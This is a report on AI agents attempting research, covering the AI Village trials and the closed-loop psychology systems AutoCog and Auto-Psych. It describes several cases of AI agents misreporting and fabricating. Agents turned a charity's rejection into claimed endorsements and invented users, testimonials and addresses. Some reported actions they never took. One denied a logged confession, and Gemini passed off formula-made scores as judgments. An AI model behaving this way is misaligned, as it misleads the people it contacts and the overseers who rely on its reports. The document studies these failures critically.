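### How a rejection became an endorsement

In October 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Opus 4.1 made an online tool that checks which benefits a person may qualify for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Only Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity, replied, and it turned down Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate emails. Kozobarich thinks the reply was probably automated.

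According to Tekofsky, Sonnet 4.5 then reasoned that Heifer had "politely declined but engaged with our outreach", and took this to mean that the charity had reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, and called this "social proof". The others repeated this in their own emails, sometimes adding that Heifer had found the tool valuable or had tested how fast it loaded. Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and Opus 4.1 eventually wrote that the charity was "deploying globally". Opus had correctly understood the rejection it had received, and its memory contained both that rejection and Sonnet's claim.

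Sonnet's misreading can't explain all the false claims, because the agents made more of them a few weeks later while promoting a daily puzzle game, when nobody had given them a false endorsement to repeat. Most of the Claude agents began accurately, but after five to ten emails they were inventing users and testimonials. Opus 4.1 told people that many teachers were already using the game in class. Across the two goals, the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained false statements. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 sent seven emails each. Gemini's were all truthful, while GPT-5's contained made-up endorsements like those in the Claude agents' emails.

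Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the Claude agents' reasoning. In her November post she wrote that the organisers hadn't noticed any such case in the Village. They then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, and her February 2026 review of the year reports 64 cases in which an agent said it would fabricate something and then did. Some agents gave fake web addresses, and others reported actions they had never taken.

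That is about one summary in 1,700, but it isn't the rate of false claims. Many summaries don't involve any claim to another person, and the emails about Heifer wouldn't count because the agents never said they were making anything up. Someone who relies on an agent's report of its own research has the same problem, because a search for stated dishonesty would miss an agent that had convinced itself of a false result.

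### What the newer agents did better

Tekofsky's review describes clear improvement during 2025. o3 often abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets and made up resources such as a phone and a budget, but the organisers hadn't seen GPT-5.2 do either. Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks that would have made Gemini 2.5 Pro give up. Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while Sonnet completed 8 of each.

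Part of the improvement came from removing an agent. The organisers retired o3 because it kept spreading false information, and its last memory file dates the retirement to 28 November (AI Digest, 2025). Output is also a doubtful measure. AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025* reports that the agents made at least 52 exhibits but got only six to appear on the museum's public hub, so most of Opus's 18 can't have been there.

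The best comparison with the trust study is a goal from May 2026, when the agents had 20 hours to produce original research. Tekofsky told them to include a design, an experiment, data, an analysis and a published write-up. AI Digest's *Perform novel research!* (2026), a summary by Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes two main projects. Neither needed human participants, since the agents studied AI models and themselves.

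In the first study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI) tested whether AI judges favour their own writing. Each model answered 30 prompts and then rated all 120 answers. In the four conditions, the judges saw the original answers, saw paraphrases, were warned about bias, or had to guess who had written each answer. Gemini at first submitted 160 scores produced by a simple formula instead of actual judgments, but GPT-5.5 detected this and the team replaced the data.

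They also caught a misleading result. Gemini correctly identified 87% of its own answers, but it had named itself as the author of 106 of the 120 answers. If it was right about 26 of its own 30, it also claimed 80 of the other 90, or 89%, so it showed no ability to recognise its own writing. On average, the four judges showed almost no preference for their own answers, though Claude and Gemini gave slightly higher ratings to answers labelled with their own name.

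The second group compared three ways of reviewing code: one agent alone, a pair working freely, and a chain of agents with fixed roles. Its first test was too easy, and all three scored 525 out of 550. In a harder version, an agent in the chain posted its suspected bugs in the public chat, where the pair could read them, which contaminated the comparison. The agents noticed the problem, and in later sessions the chain did about 13% worse than the single agent.

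Both groups collected data under their experimental conditions and finished a write-up. The agents in September 2025 hadn't managed to do this with an actual experiment. Both groups still made serious mistakes, but they found several in time to repair the study. Their task was also easier than the one in September, because they could rerun a failed condition in minutes without recruiting anyone.

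It is less clear that the agents improved at organising events. For their first event, in 2025, they sent venues eight emails in 26 days, and the organisers had to tell them to choose a park. For their second, in June 2026, they had a venue on the first day, but an experienced human organiser had offered them two options and signed the rental agreement (AI Digest, *Village Echoes*, 2026). Fifteen people came, compared with about 23 the year before. Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was consolidating its memory.

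### What an outside observer still saw

By August 2026 the Village had 27 agents running eight hours a day. Kozobarich still described agents that trusted incomplete memories, left records unread, didn't know when a task was finished and treated agreement as evidence. Some of her examples, including the Mosaic and Heifer, date from 2025 and aren't evidence about newer models, but others involve agents that arrived later.

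In one case, the agents were building a game in which a secret saboteur had to hide a reference to an egg in the code. Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was the saboteur, then denied having done so. Opus 4.6 showed the log with the time of the message, but Sonnet insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with the chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Opus 4.5, which had first noticed the confession, apologised for spreading unverified information.

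Newer agents have also begun to attempt too little, the opposite of the failure in the Mosaic. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader* describes a goal from summer 2026 in which agents had to train an existing AI model further so that it could lead them. They used 35 training examples, although Tekofsky says that even simple behaviour usually takes hundreds, and picked a model too small to do anything in the Village except post a message. The organisers had to ask them to use a better one. Tekofsky contrasts this with the previous year's trust study and suggests that the agents now attempt the smallest version of a task that a person might have meant. In an experiment with human participants, that habit could lead them to run two conditions that fit the budget, or a survey with no conditions.

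Memory remains a weak point even in recent models. AI Digest's November profile, *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), finds that the agent's errors come mostly from recall rather than measurement, and that the remedy is to reread the original.

### Competing explanations

Weak models are the best explanation for the invented resources, since o3 made up placeholders even with an empty memory and other models in the same environment didn't do this. To test whether their own software was holding the agents back, the organisers also ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Binksmith's team noticed no major difference in four months, though a scaffold built for research might still do better. The Village normally has only one copy of each model, so it's also hard to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of what that copy has stored in its memory.

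Poor screen control accounts for the misclicks and much of the lost time. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a comparison of long trials like the Village, lists trouble with graphical interfaces among the main obstacles to basic tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2, which can't process images and works only through typed commands, manages "pretty well", according to Binksmith, though it sometimes needs other agents to click for it. Better screen control wouldn't have stopped the agents from inventing endorsements, since they had no trouble writing the emails that contained them.

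The evidence on how groups affect agents' work is mixed. The contact list spread because agents believed each other, and Kozobarich cites a controlled experiment on the "Mandela effect", or shared false memory, in which agents adopted false claims after other agents gave persuasive evidence for them. But when the organisers gave some of the Village's goals to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole group. The group can also correct mistakes, as GPT-5.5 did with Gemini's scores. The outcome may depend on whether an agent checks the original data or only asks what the others think.

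Kozobarich emphasizes the lack of a clear signal that a task is complete. This would explain why agents sometimes do far too much and sometimes far too little. During technical trouble, for example, Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then stopped 80 minutes early. The research goal supports this explanation somewhat, because Tekofsky had listed the stages that a study needed and both main groups completed them. But those agents were also newer than the ones in the trust study, and the list didn't keep every agent on task. Sonnet 4.5 spent the same week adding "secrets" to a virtual world it had built, increasing their number from 17,050 to 1,265,000.

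## Systems that run repeated experiments on people to improve a theory

Psychologists usually test a theory, see where it fails, change it and test it again. A closed loop automates this cycle, using the results of each experiment to revise the theory and choose the next experiment. In June 2026 two university groups published closed loops that recruit human participants. Jagadish and colleagues built AutoCog, mainly at Princeton, and Prystawski and colleagues built Auto-Psych at Stanford.

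In both systems, a theory is a short program that calculates how likely a participant is to give each possible answer to a question. People supplied the task, the ethics approval and the seed theories, which are existing theories from which the search starts. People also wrote the papers, so unlike the pipeline built by Wehr and colleagues, neither system covers this last stage of a study.

### One cycle of AutoCog

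AutoCog studies how people choose between two products when experts disagree about them. The screen shows each expert's rating of both products and how often that expert is right. Participants make about 96 choices, each time picking the product they think is better, and never learn during the task whether they were correct.

Suppose three experts are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rate product A 5, 0 and 0, and product B 2, 2 and 1. Someone using a rule called take-the-best would follow the most accurate expert who rates the two products differently, and choose A. Someone using tallying would count how many experts prefer each product, and choose B by two to one. A third rule, weighted addition, multiplies each rating by the expert's accuracy and adds the results. A scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and B scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.7 × 1 = 4.1, so A wins.

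One person's answer is weak evidence of which rule people use, because people also guess and make mistakes. Every theory in AutoCog therefore includes some random guessing, and each experiment uses many pairs of products.

A cycle starts with two rival theories, such as take-the-best and tallying. For each theory, an agent proposes an experiment that should favour it and a statistic that should distinguish the two theories, such as how often people side with the most accurate expert. Before recruiting anyone, the program simulates participants who follow each theory. It accepts the experiment if the simulations suggest that 25 people would be enough to tell the theories apart. If none of an agent's attempts passes, the program uses the last one.

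The program then recruits 25 people for each of the two experiments. An agent called the arbiter compares their answers with the simulated ones and chooses which theory to change. The change can be new code for the same theory or a new theory. Another agent writes up to ten versions, and the program keeps the one that comes closest to the results of all experiments so far. The stronger theory stays for the next cycle.

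Jagadish and colleagues illustrate this with simulated participants who used weighted addition, which was not among the seeds. They sided with the most accurate expert less often than take-the-best predicted but more often than tallying did. The arbiter concluded that both the number of experts and their accuracy mattered, and the next theory was weighted addition.

### Finding a theory that the researchers already know

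That illustration is an example of ground-truth recovery, in which researchers generate answers from a rule they know, leave that rule out of the seeds and see whether the system finds it. They use this test because nobody knows the true theory of human choice, so they can't check directly whether a system has found it.

Jagadish and colleagues ran this procedure five times for each of the three rules above, with five cycles per run. To score a theory, they compared the share of people it predicts will choose product B with the share under the true rule, squared the difference and averaged the results over all pairs. The theories AutoCog found had an average error of 0.013, compared with 0.066 for the seeds. The better of the two final theories in each run averaged 0.0025, but choosing it required knowing the true rule, which a researcher with human data wouldn't know.

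AutoCog handled noisy data well. When the researchers replaced half of the simulated answers with coin flips, the error was only 0.011. It was worse at finding the underlying reasoning. Another language model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely each theory's mechanism matched the true one, with 0.5 meaning partial overlap. The average was 0.70 without noise and 0.53 when coin flips replaced three quarters of the answers.

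AutoCog could also have recovered well-known rules from memory, since language models have read about them. The researchers therefore tested it on six strange rules, including "take-the-worst", which starts with the least accurate expert, and one that always repeats the previous answer. For four of the six, AutoCog found the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs. For the other two, the paper reports that behaviour aligned after 20 cycles, but the errors of 0.14 and 0.21 are larger than the seeds' error in the main test. So AutoCog isn't limited to rules from its training data, but it is much worse at recovering some unusual ones.

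### Two runs with human participants

In the first human run, the ratings were only 0 or 1, and the seeds were take-the-best and weighted addition. (One passage in the paper names other seeds, but the rest is consistent with these.) AutoCog ran ten experiments with 250 people over five cycles. The error of its best theory fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. The square roots of these errors show that a typical prediction was off by about 30 percentage points at first and 10 at the end.

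In the winning theory, people weight each expert by the expert's accuracy raised to a power γ, which varies from person to person. Suppose the 90% expert prefers A, and the 80% and 70% experts prefer B. If γ is 0, every expert has a weight of 1 and B wins two to one, as in tallying. If γ is 1, the rule is weighted addition, and B wins by 1.5 to 0.9. If γ is 10, the most accurate expert outweighs the other two combined, and A wins by 0.35 to 0.14. One formula with three free parameters therefore covers all three rules.

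The fall in error overstates how well this theory works, because the loop had chosen it for matching those same ten experiments. On data from an older study, its error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for weighted addition, which means a typical miss of about 19 percentage points instead of 23. Jagadish and colleagues note that two earlier projects had independently arrived at an equivalent model. They think AutoCog is unlikely to have copied it, since those models became public after the training cutoff of its language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

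The second run also had ten experiments with 25 people each, but the experts could now give ratings above 1. The seed theories this time were take-the-best and tallying, which both ignore the size of the difference between two ratings. AutoCog dropped them within two cycles, and its final theories had an error of 0.018, compared with 0.138 for the seeds. Part of this improvement was easy to get, because any theory that used the size of the ratings had information that the seeds ignored.

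One of the final theories, "Diminishing Returns WADD", is weighted addition with a twist: each extra point matters less as a rating gets higher. It replaces a rating x with

u(x) = (x + s)ᵃ − sᵃ

where s is a positive number and a lies between 0.1 and 1. If a is 0.5 and s is 1, ratings of 1, 2 and 5 are worth 0.41, 0.73 and 1.45. In the example with three experts, A now scores 1.30 and B scores 1.53, so the choice switches from A to B. A's one excellent rating no longer makes up for its two zeros.

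Under the other final theory, people treat each rating as either good enough or not. Its error was also 0.018, so the loop hadn't produced a single best theory. The researchers chose diminishing returns themselves, because it predicted a nearly even split for only 20% of the pairs, compared with 54% for the rival theory. Their choice was reasonable, and it determined which theory they tested next.

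### Testing the theory on new people

Jagadish and colleagues designed a preregistered follow-up with 150 new participants. The first 50 saw pairs for which the diminishing-returns rule and an older one predicted opposite choices (H1). The other 100 took part in two further tests.

One test compared equal steps at different points on the scale (H2). For example, product A might have ratings of (1, 4) and product B (0, 5), with everything else the same. Each product is one point ahead on one rating, but A's advantage is at the low end, where a point should matter more. The last test moved a whole comparison up the scale (H3). People might first choose between products rated (2, 0) and (0, 2), and later between products rated (5, 3) and (3, 5). The preference should be weaker in the second case.

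| Prediction | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| H1: choices fit diminishing returns better than weighted addition | 63.2% against 36.8% | 11 to 42 points |
| H1: better than tallying | 67.8% against 32.2% | 23 to 48 points |
| H1: better than take-the-best | 63.4% against 36.6% | 13 to 40 points |
| H2: people prefer the advantage at the low end | 58.2% | 54.3% to 62.1% |
| H3: the preference weakens higher up the scale | 77.4% falls to 74.5% | −0.3 to 6.1 points |

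The first two predictions held up well, but the evidence for the third is weak. Its p-value of .036 comes from a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. The researchers had preregistered that test, so they didn't choose it to get a significant result. But a two-tailed test would give about .07, and the interval includes zero. With the values of a and s used above, the gap between 0 and 2 is worth 0.73, and the gap between 3 and 5 only 0.45. How much this difference should change people's choices depends on how much they guess, but a drop of 2.9 points is small.

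The follow-up also left out the theory that had tied with diminishing returns. That theory could explain both H2 and H3 if most people set "good enough" near the bottom of the scale. A rating of 1 would then often pass where 0 fails, while 4 and 5 would both pass.

The paper calls diminishing sensitivity to ratings a previously unreported regularity, but notes that it echoes prospect theory. Prospect theory, published in 1979, already included the idea that people become less sensitive to gains and losses as these get larger. AutoCog's contribution is better described as evidence that this familiar idea applies to a new kind of choice.

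### How Auto-Psych chooses its questions

Auto-Psych usually compares more than two theories at once. It chooses its questions by calculating their expected information gain, which is how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, averaged over the answers people might give.

In one of its tasks, participants see two sequences of coin flips and choose the one that looks more random. Suppose one theory holds that sequences look random when heads and tails are balanced, and another that they look random when they have no obvious pattern. The program considers asking about HTHTHTHT, which is perfectly balanced, and HTTHHHTH, which has less of a pattern. A fair coin is equally likely to produce either, but the balance theory might predict that 10% of people will choose the second sequence, and the pattern theory 90%.

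If the theories start out equally likely and one participant chooses the second sequence, the pattern theory becomes nine times as likely as its rival. The opposite answer would favour the balance theory just as strongly. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories give 1 bit of uncertainty. After either answer, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits. If the theories had predicted 40% and 60%, the gain would be only 0.03 bits. If they had both predicted 70%, it would be zero.

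Auto-Psych does this calculation for all the theories still under consideration and for 40 answers to each pair of sequences. It chooses pairs one at a time, picking whichever should add the most information to those already chosen, so that it doesn't ask nearly the same question repeatedly.

The calculation's weakness is that it considers only theories already on the list. If both theories predict 70% for a question and the true figure is 20%, asking it would expose a serious fault in both, yet its expected gain is zero. Prystawski and colleagues cite simulations in which experiments chosen at random sometimes led to better estimates of the truth than experiments designed to separate theories. In a test of AutoCog, designed experiments did better. It recovered take-the-worst in two of three runs and the rule of repeating the last answer in all three when agents designed the experiments,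 but never recovered either rule with random ones. Both results come from simulations, and AutoCog's rests on only a few runs.

### Criticism and revision

Auto-Psych also searches for faults that all its theories share. After each experiment, a critic agent writes eight statistics that the best theory might predict wrongly, such as how often people choose the sequence with the longer streak. The program then simulates many sets of answers from that theory and tests, at the 5% level, whether the human value of each statistic is unusual among the simulated values.

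Six theorist agents then receive the list of failures. Three look for new ideas, two refine the best theory and one refines another. Each describes its theory in one to three plain sentences and then writes it as a program. They repeat this for up to five rounds, so one experiment can produce up to 30 candidate theories. The system keeps at most eight of the best-predicting theories and then chooses the next questions. A run has three experiments.

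The critic will often report problems even when a theory is true. With eight independent statistics, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 34%. The program calculates a correction for this but still passes on failures that are not significant after the correction. This regularly gives the agents reasons to add to their theories, though a new theory is kept only if it predicts well.

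Prystawski and colleagues also tested whether Auto-Psych could recover a known theory. They removed one seed theory at a time and used it to generate the answers. The theories Auto-Psych found were consistently closer to the missing seed than the best remaining seed was. Auto-Psych did even better with four "alien" theories, such as one on which more heads make a sequence look more random, though it ran only once on each. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that the alien theories may have been easier to find because they were simpler.

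### Coins, reference games and numbers

For the coin sequences, Auto-Psych ran nine experiments with 359 people, who made 23,104 choices. They preferred sequences that switched often between heads and tails, as in earlier studies, which is some reassurance that the automated experiments worked. All three runs found a theory that fitted the answers much better than the four seed theories from the literature. Based on the paper's fit statistics, the best of these made the average answer about 12% more probable than the best seed theory did.

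The second topic was reference games, which test how people work out what a speaker means. For example, a listener might see a blue square, a green square and a green circle. If the speaker can say only one word and says "green", most listeners choose the green square, because a speaker who meant the circle would have said "circle".

The seed theories in this study were harder to outperform. Before collecting any new data, Prystawski and colleagues had Auto-Psych's agents develop theories using about 50,000 answers from five published papers. Ten of these theories and two textbook models became the seeds for nine new experiments, which included 1,659 people after exclusions.

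The researchers then ran a preregistered test of the best theory from each run on 1,108 new people. The first run's theory clearly beat the best of the ten agent-written seeds (z = 5.64), and the third run's beat it less clearly (z = 2.66). The second run's theory was no better than that seed (z = 0.34).

The theories disagreed on half of the questions in this test, and the other half were random. The random half is the better guide to how well a theory works in general. The first winner's advantage was less than half as large on the random half, and the second winner did slightly worse than the seed. The third did about equally well on both halves.

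Even the clearest of these improvements in predicting what listeners do was small. Over all 14,404 answers, the first winner assigned the average answer a probability about 1.4% higher than the best seed did. Even a difference this small is easy to detect with so much data.

The third topic, the number game, involved no new participants. People in this game see a few numbers, such as 8, 16 and 32, and judge whether another number belongs with them. Auto-Psych chose which answers to reveal from an existing set of 272,700, and its best theories beat the seed theories on questions it had never selected. This tests the system's search for theories well, but it doesn't show that the system can run a study.

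### Errors in the software

All nine coin experiments had the trial-order fault mentioned earlier. Everyone saw the pairs in the order Auto-Psych had selected them, with the most informative first. People may get tired or change their approach over 64 questions, and those changes would be mixed up with the differences between early and late pairs. The error doesn't obviously favour one theory, but a flexible theory could fit the effects of tiredness as if they were effects of the coin sequences.

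The researchers' template, as printed in the paper's appendix, randomises which sequence appears on the left but does not shuffle the order of the pairs. The researchers instructed the agent to copy the template and change only the sequences, so an agent that noticed the problem would have had to disobey them to fix it. An automatic check rejected pages with stray asterisks, but the listed requirements did not include trial order.

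The template protected Auto-Psych from the mistake that ruined the AI Village's study. Each participant judges many different pairs, so the page already includes the comparison and no agent has to remember to assign people to conditions. But any error in a fixed template recurs in every experiment that uses it.

A second bug affected the calculation of how well the theories predicted. In one coin run, it deleted six of the eight theories carried over from the first experiment at the start of the second. The run still ended with a theory that beat the seed theories, but nobody knows what the deleted theories would have led to.

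The researchers also stepped in once. After the first coin experiment, the program was about to discard all but one theory, so they loosened its rule for discarding theories. Prystawski and colleagues report all three problems in footnotes.

### Better predictions or better theories

Auto-Psych's winning coin theory has 17 parameters for the whole group and six more for each participant, which comes to more than 2,000 individual values. The most complex seed theory has seven parameters, none of them specific to a participant. The program scored each theory by how well it predicted each answer after being fitted to all the other answers, including those from the same person. Part of the new theory's advantage may therefore come from having parameters fitted to each participant. Giving the seed theories individual parameters too would have made the comparison fairer.

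The best reference-game theory also has 17 parameters, compared with at most seven for the seeds. It outperformed them on new people, so the extra complexity can't only be fitting noise. But it's hard to see the theory as one idea. According to it, listeners expect speakers to mean objects with more features, but when a word fits three or four objects, they favour the one with the fewest or the most features and avoid those in between.

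To see how much of this complexity was necessary, Prystawski and colleagues removed parts from each winning theory one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal worsened predictions least. Removing the first five parts of the reference-game theory made almost no difference. One of these parts concerned objects shown in black and white, although every object was in colour. After a few removals, though, predictions got worse quickly. Even the trimmed theories for coins and reference games had more parameters than any seed.

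Auto-Psych's theorist agents had instructions to propose a single mechanism rather than combine several. But an agent refining a theory could add a component from another theory, and the next agent could do the same. The AI Village's scavenger hunt grew in much the same way. Auto-Psych at least tests whether its theories predict well, which limits this growth but doesn't prevent it.

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) argue in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* that such systems often favour models that predict accurately over those with a plausible structure. Their system, DisCo, rejects models with an invalid structure and removes redundant parameters.

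It's also uncertain whether the programs match their descriptions. AutoCog checks that a theory's code runs and predicts the data, but Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't check whether the code matches the theory's description. In the code for the "good enough" theory, for example, each simulated person's threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 10, whatever the highest rating is. If ratings stop at 5, a simulated person with a threshold of 7 finds nothing good enough and has to guess. The description doesn't mention such people, but they may be one reason the theory so often predicted an even split.

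Auto-Psych has a similar gap. It checks whether a program runs, can be fitted reliably and differs from existing programs, but the paper describes no test of whether the program matches the theorist's sentences. People will read those sentences and may take the program's successful predictions as support for them.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a related system for simulated chemical reactions, blood glucose and nerve cells. It also chooses experiments by expected information gain, but it uses a language model only to propose new models. Different mechanisms can give similar predictions, so good predictions can't show which mechanism is right. Murphy therefore scores the system on how well it predicts new experiments, not on whether it finds the true mechanism. For one simulated reaction, the system produced a formula in which the rate levels off, although the true rate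 keeps rising.

Both psychology systems also worked within narrow limits. AutoCog could change the number of experts, their accuracy, the highest possible rating and the ratings themselves. Auto-Psych could choose which sequences or objects to show. Neither could change the task or measure something else, so neither had to turn a vague question, such as one about trust, into an experiment. Within those limits, both used people's answers to design the next experiment, which the AI Village's agents didn't manage to do.

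A later test raises the question of how much the human answers contributed. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran AutoCog for 25 cycles with a model called Centaur in place of the participants. Centaur had been trained on people's answers in 160 earlier experiments. On the ten experiments from AutoCog's second human run, the resulting theories had errors of 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two seeds. The theories that AutoCog had found with real people had an error of 0.018, but they had the advantage of being developed on those experiments.

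New human data improved the search only a little in this task. That may not hold elsewhere, because the experiments were close to ones in Centaur's training data and this was a single run. The loop also cannot detect when a theory fits Centaur but not people. Jagadish and colleagues therefore suggest using simulated participants for the early cycles and switching to people once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from Centaur's training data.

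## Approval, accounts, money and instruments: what people still supplied

AutoCog and Auto-Psych collected usable answers from more than 2,500 people, and no agent had to solve a CAPTCHA or wait for a confirmation email. The AI Village's agents struggled with these steps for days and recruited 39 people. Much of the difference comes from what people had arranged before the agents started. The table compares these three attempts with Virtuous Machines, a pipeline built by Wehr and colleagues at the Brisbane company Explore Science.

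| Stage | AI Village | Virtuous Machines | AutoCog | Auto-Psych |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Agents, within the organisers' broad goal | Agents, within three tasks that people chose | People chose the task and two theories; agents designed each experiment | People chose the tasks and first theories; a calculation picked the questions |
| Instrument | Agents, in Typeform | People, as a finished web page | People designed the task; software added the agents' ratings | People wrote a template; an agent filled it in |
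| Ethics approval | None | People, from an Australian committee | People, from Princeton's board | People, from Stanford's board |
| Accounts | Organisers supplied Google accounts; an agent opened the Typeform account | People | People | People |
| Payment | None to participants; organisers bought the survey plan | Company, about $4,500 | Researchers, $0.80 a person | Researchers, $1.40 or $0.50 a person |
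| Launch | Agents | An agent drafted the listing; a person published it | Software | Software |
| Monitoring | Organisers | Two experimenters | Software tracked completion | Software tracked completion |
| Analysis | Agents | Agents | Agents and software; people compared the final theories | Agents and software; people compared the final theories |
| Write-up | Agents | Agents; people picked some figures | People | People |

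The village's agents covered more of these stages than the agents in any other attempt, and their study was the only one that failed as an experiment. Any comparison of the results also has to account for the help people gave in each attempt.

### The claims to be first

Wehr and colleagues write that, as far as they know, theirs was the first autonomous, end-to-end online experiment with human participants. An agent wrote and ran the code that created a draft study on Prolific, including the sample size and entry requirements. A person then checked the draft and published it, which is the obvious objection to calling the experiment autonomous. The researchers say the human step wasn't technically necessary, since one more request to Prolific would have published the study. Their claim is believable because AutoCog and Auto-Psych later launched their studies automatically.

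The instrument is a bigger problem for the claim, because people gave the agents a working web page that already contained the consent form, a visual memory test, a mental rotation test and a questionnaire about mental imagery. Each study took the system about 17 hours and $114 in computing costs. On average, preparing the study for launch took 30 seconds and eight cents of that, because so little remained to be done.

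The journal version, *Closing the Empirical Loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2026), describes three studies that the system "autonomously designed and executed". Only the first collected data, from 288 people, and the other two analysed the same answers. The agents had calculated that the second study needed 120 participants and the third 566. After dropouts, the third had 277, about half the number calculated. So the first study was the only one in which the agents' calculation determined how many people to recruit.

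Jagadish and colleagues make the narrower claim that AutoCog is the first system of its kind to run every stage from proposing an experiment to revising a theory without a researcher stepping in, and to search for theories rather than only for formulas that fit existing data. These stages start after people have chosen the task and end before people write the paper. Within those limits, AutoCog went further than Virtuous Machines because nobody had to approve each new experiment.

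But Jagadish and colleagues also write that all these stages run "using an LLM agent", although data collection did not. The agents only specified the experts' accuracy and the ratings. One existing program turned this into a web page, and another, AutoRA, recruited people through Prolific and returned their answers. *AutoRA* (Musslick et al., 2024) had already described software with separate components for designing experiments, collecting data and finding theories. AutoCog went further by having language models write the theories and experiments. The agents in Virtuous Machines did more of the recruitment work than AutoCog's, even though a person made the final click.

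Prystawski and colleagues don't claim to be first. They describe the other two systems as concurrent and complementary.

### Better models or better preparation

Virtuous Machines recruited 288 participants and the village only 39. The agents in Virtuous Machines had a connection to Prolific and money to pay people, so they didn't need social media accounts. Newer models don't account for the difference. Wehr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3, Pixtral Large and two older OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini. The village also had Gemini 2.5 Pro, and several of its other agents, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, were newer than anything in Virtuous Machines.

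Paid recruitment can also be cheap. At the rates in the table, paying participants for all 38 experiments in the AutoCog and Auto-Psych loops cost about $1,800 before Prolific's fees.

AutoCog ran on a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Auto-Psych ran on two, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models' abilities probably mattered most for writing theories as programs and much less for recruitment, which ordinary software handled.

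It is harder to say why the village's experiment had no random assignment. A template with the conditions built in would have prevented the problem, but a newer model might have noticed it without one. The agents that did original research in May 2026 built their own conditions, though they had no human participants. Someone could test the two explanations by giving current agents only what the village's agents had in 2025, or by giving the 2025 agents a template, a budget and a Prolific account.

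### Why an agent can't approve its own study

An agent can't approve its own experiment because it lacks permission, as a professor does. This is different from lacking a skill, such as the ability to choose the right statistical test.

The US federal rules on human subjects, often called the Common Rule, place duties on both the institution and the investigator. For research that isn't exempt, the investigator generally has to obtain informed consent before anyone takes part. People must be told what the study is for, how long it will take, what risks are foreseeable, how far their records will stay confidential, and whom to contact with questions about the research or their rights. The investigator can't change an approved study until the review board has approved the change, except to remove an immediate hazard. If something unexpected puts people at risk, the board must be told promptly.

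The rules refer to an investigator "whether professional or student", which implies that the investigator is a person. They may not have applied to the village trial, because they cover only research with federal involvement. But telling participants that a board had approved the study would have been false whether or not the law required approval.

The rule about changes matters most for a closed loop, which is designed to change its own experiments. AutoCog ran 20 experiments under a Princeton protocol called "Towards a unified understanding and reliable estimation of cognitive processes", whose title doesn't mention a particular task. The consent screen told people to expect simple computerised tasks and perhaps mild fatigue or boredom. The agents could change so little about the task that one experiment could hardly be riskier than the last.

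AutoCog's narrow limits make it a weaker test of research ability, but they probably also allowed people to approve its experiments in advance. An agent that could change the task might decide to show people wrong medical answers, as Kim and colleagues did, and would then have to stop and go back to the board. Agents with more freedom to choose their research questions will need human approval more often.

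Ethics approval can also limit which questions an agent can study. Wehr and colleagues restricted their idea-generating agent to the three available tasks partly because of what the approval covered.

### Who keeps the promises

A consent form contains promises that outlast the study. If a participant writes six months later to ask who has seen their answers, or to have them deleted, somebody has to read the message, find the record and have the authority to act. The village's organisers retired o3 ten weeks after the experiment ended, so a form that named o3 as the contact would soon have been useless. Even an agent still in service might have dropped the promise from its notes. When an employee leaves, the employer can take over their promises. A participant can't rely much on an agent's promise unless a person or organisation has agreed to honour it.

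This is why the false claims about pay, confidentiality and ethics approval in September 2025 were more serious than the broken links. Tekofsky reports that the organisers sent three messages to keep the agents from misleading participants.

The purpose-built systems left less to the agents' judgment. Auto-Psych's software adds the Stanford team's consent form to every experiment. In Virtuous Machines, the recruitment platforms removed identifying information before the agents could see it, so they could not leak it. Such safeguards are more reliable than telling an agent to behave well. Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, warn that instructions and ethical training may fail when an agent meets a problem its training didn't cover.

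Participants are also promised pay, and in these systems people set the rates. AutoCog paid $0.80 for six to eight minutes, or $6 to $8 an hour. Auto-Psych paid about $15 an hour for the coin experiments and $12 for the reference games. An agent with a fixed budget and a target for statistical power would have an incentive to pay participants less, so it makes sense for a person to set a minimum.

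Hosseini and colleagues also describe a "responsibility gap". In their view, a machine can't be held accountable because it isn't a moral agent, but a supervisor who couldn't check its work isn't fully responsible either. Auto-Psych's failure to shuffle its trials doesn't fall into this gap, because the researchers' own template contained the error and they reported it. A clearer case would be an agent that wrote its own web page and upset participants with something its supervisor had no realistic chance of finding.

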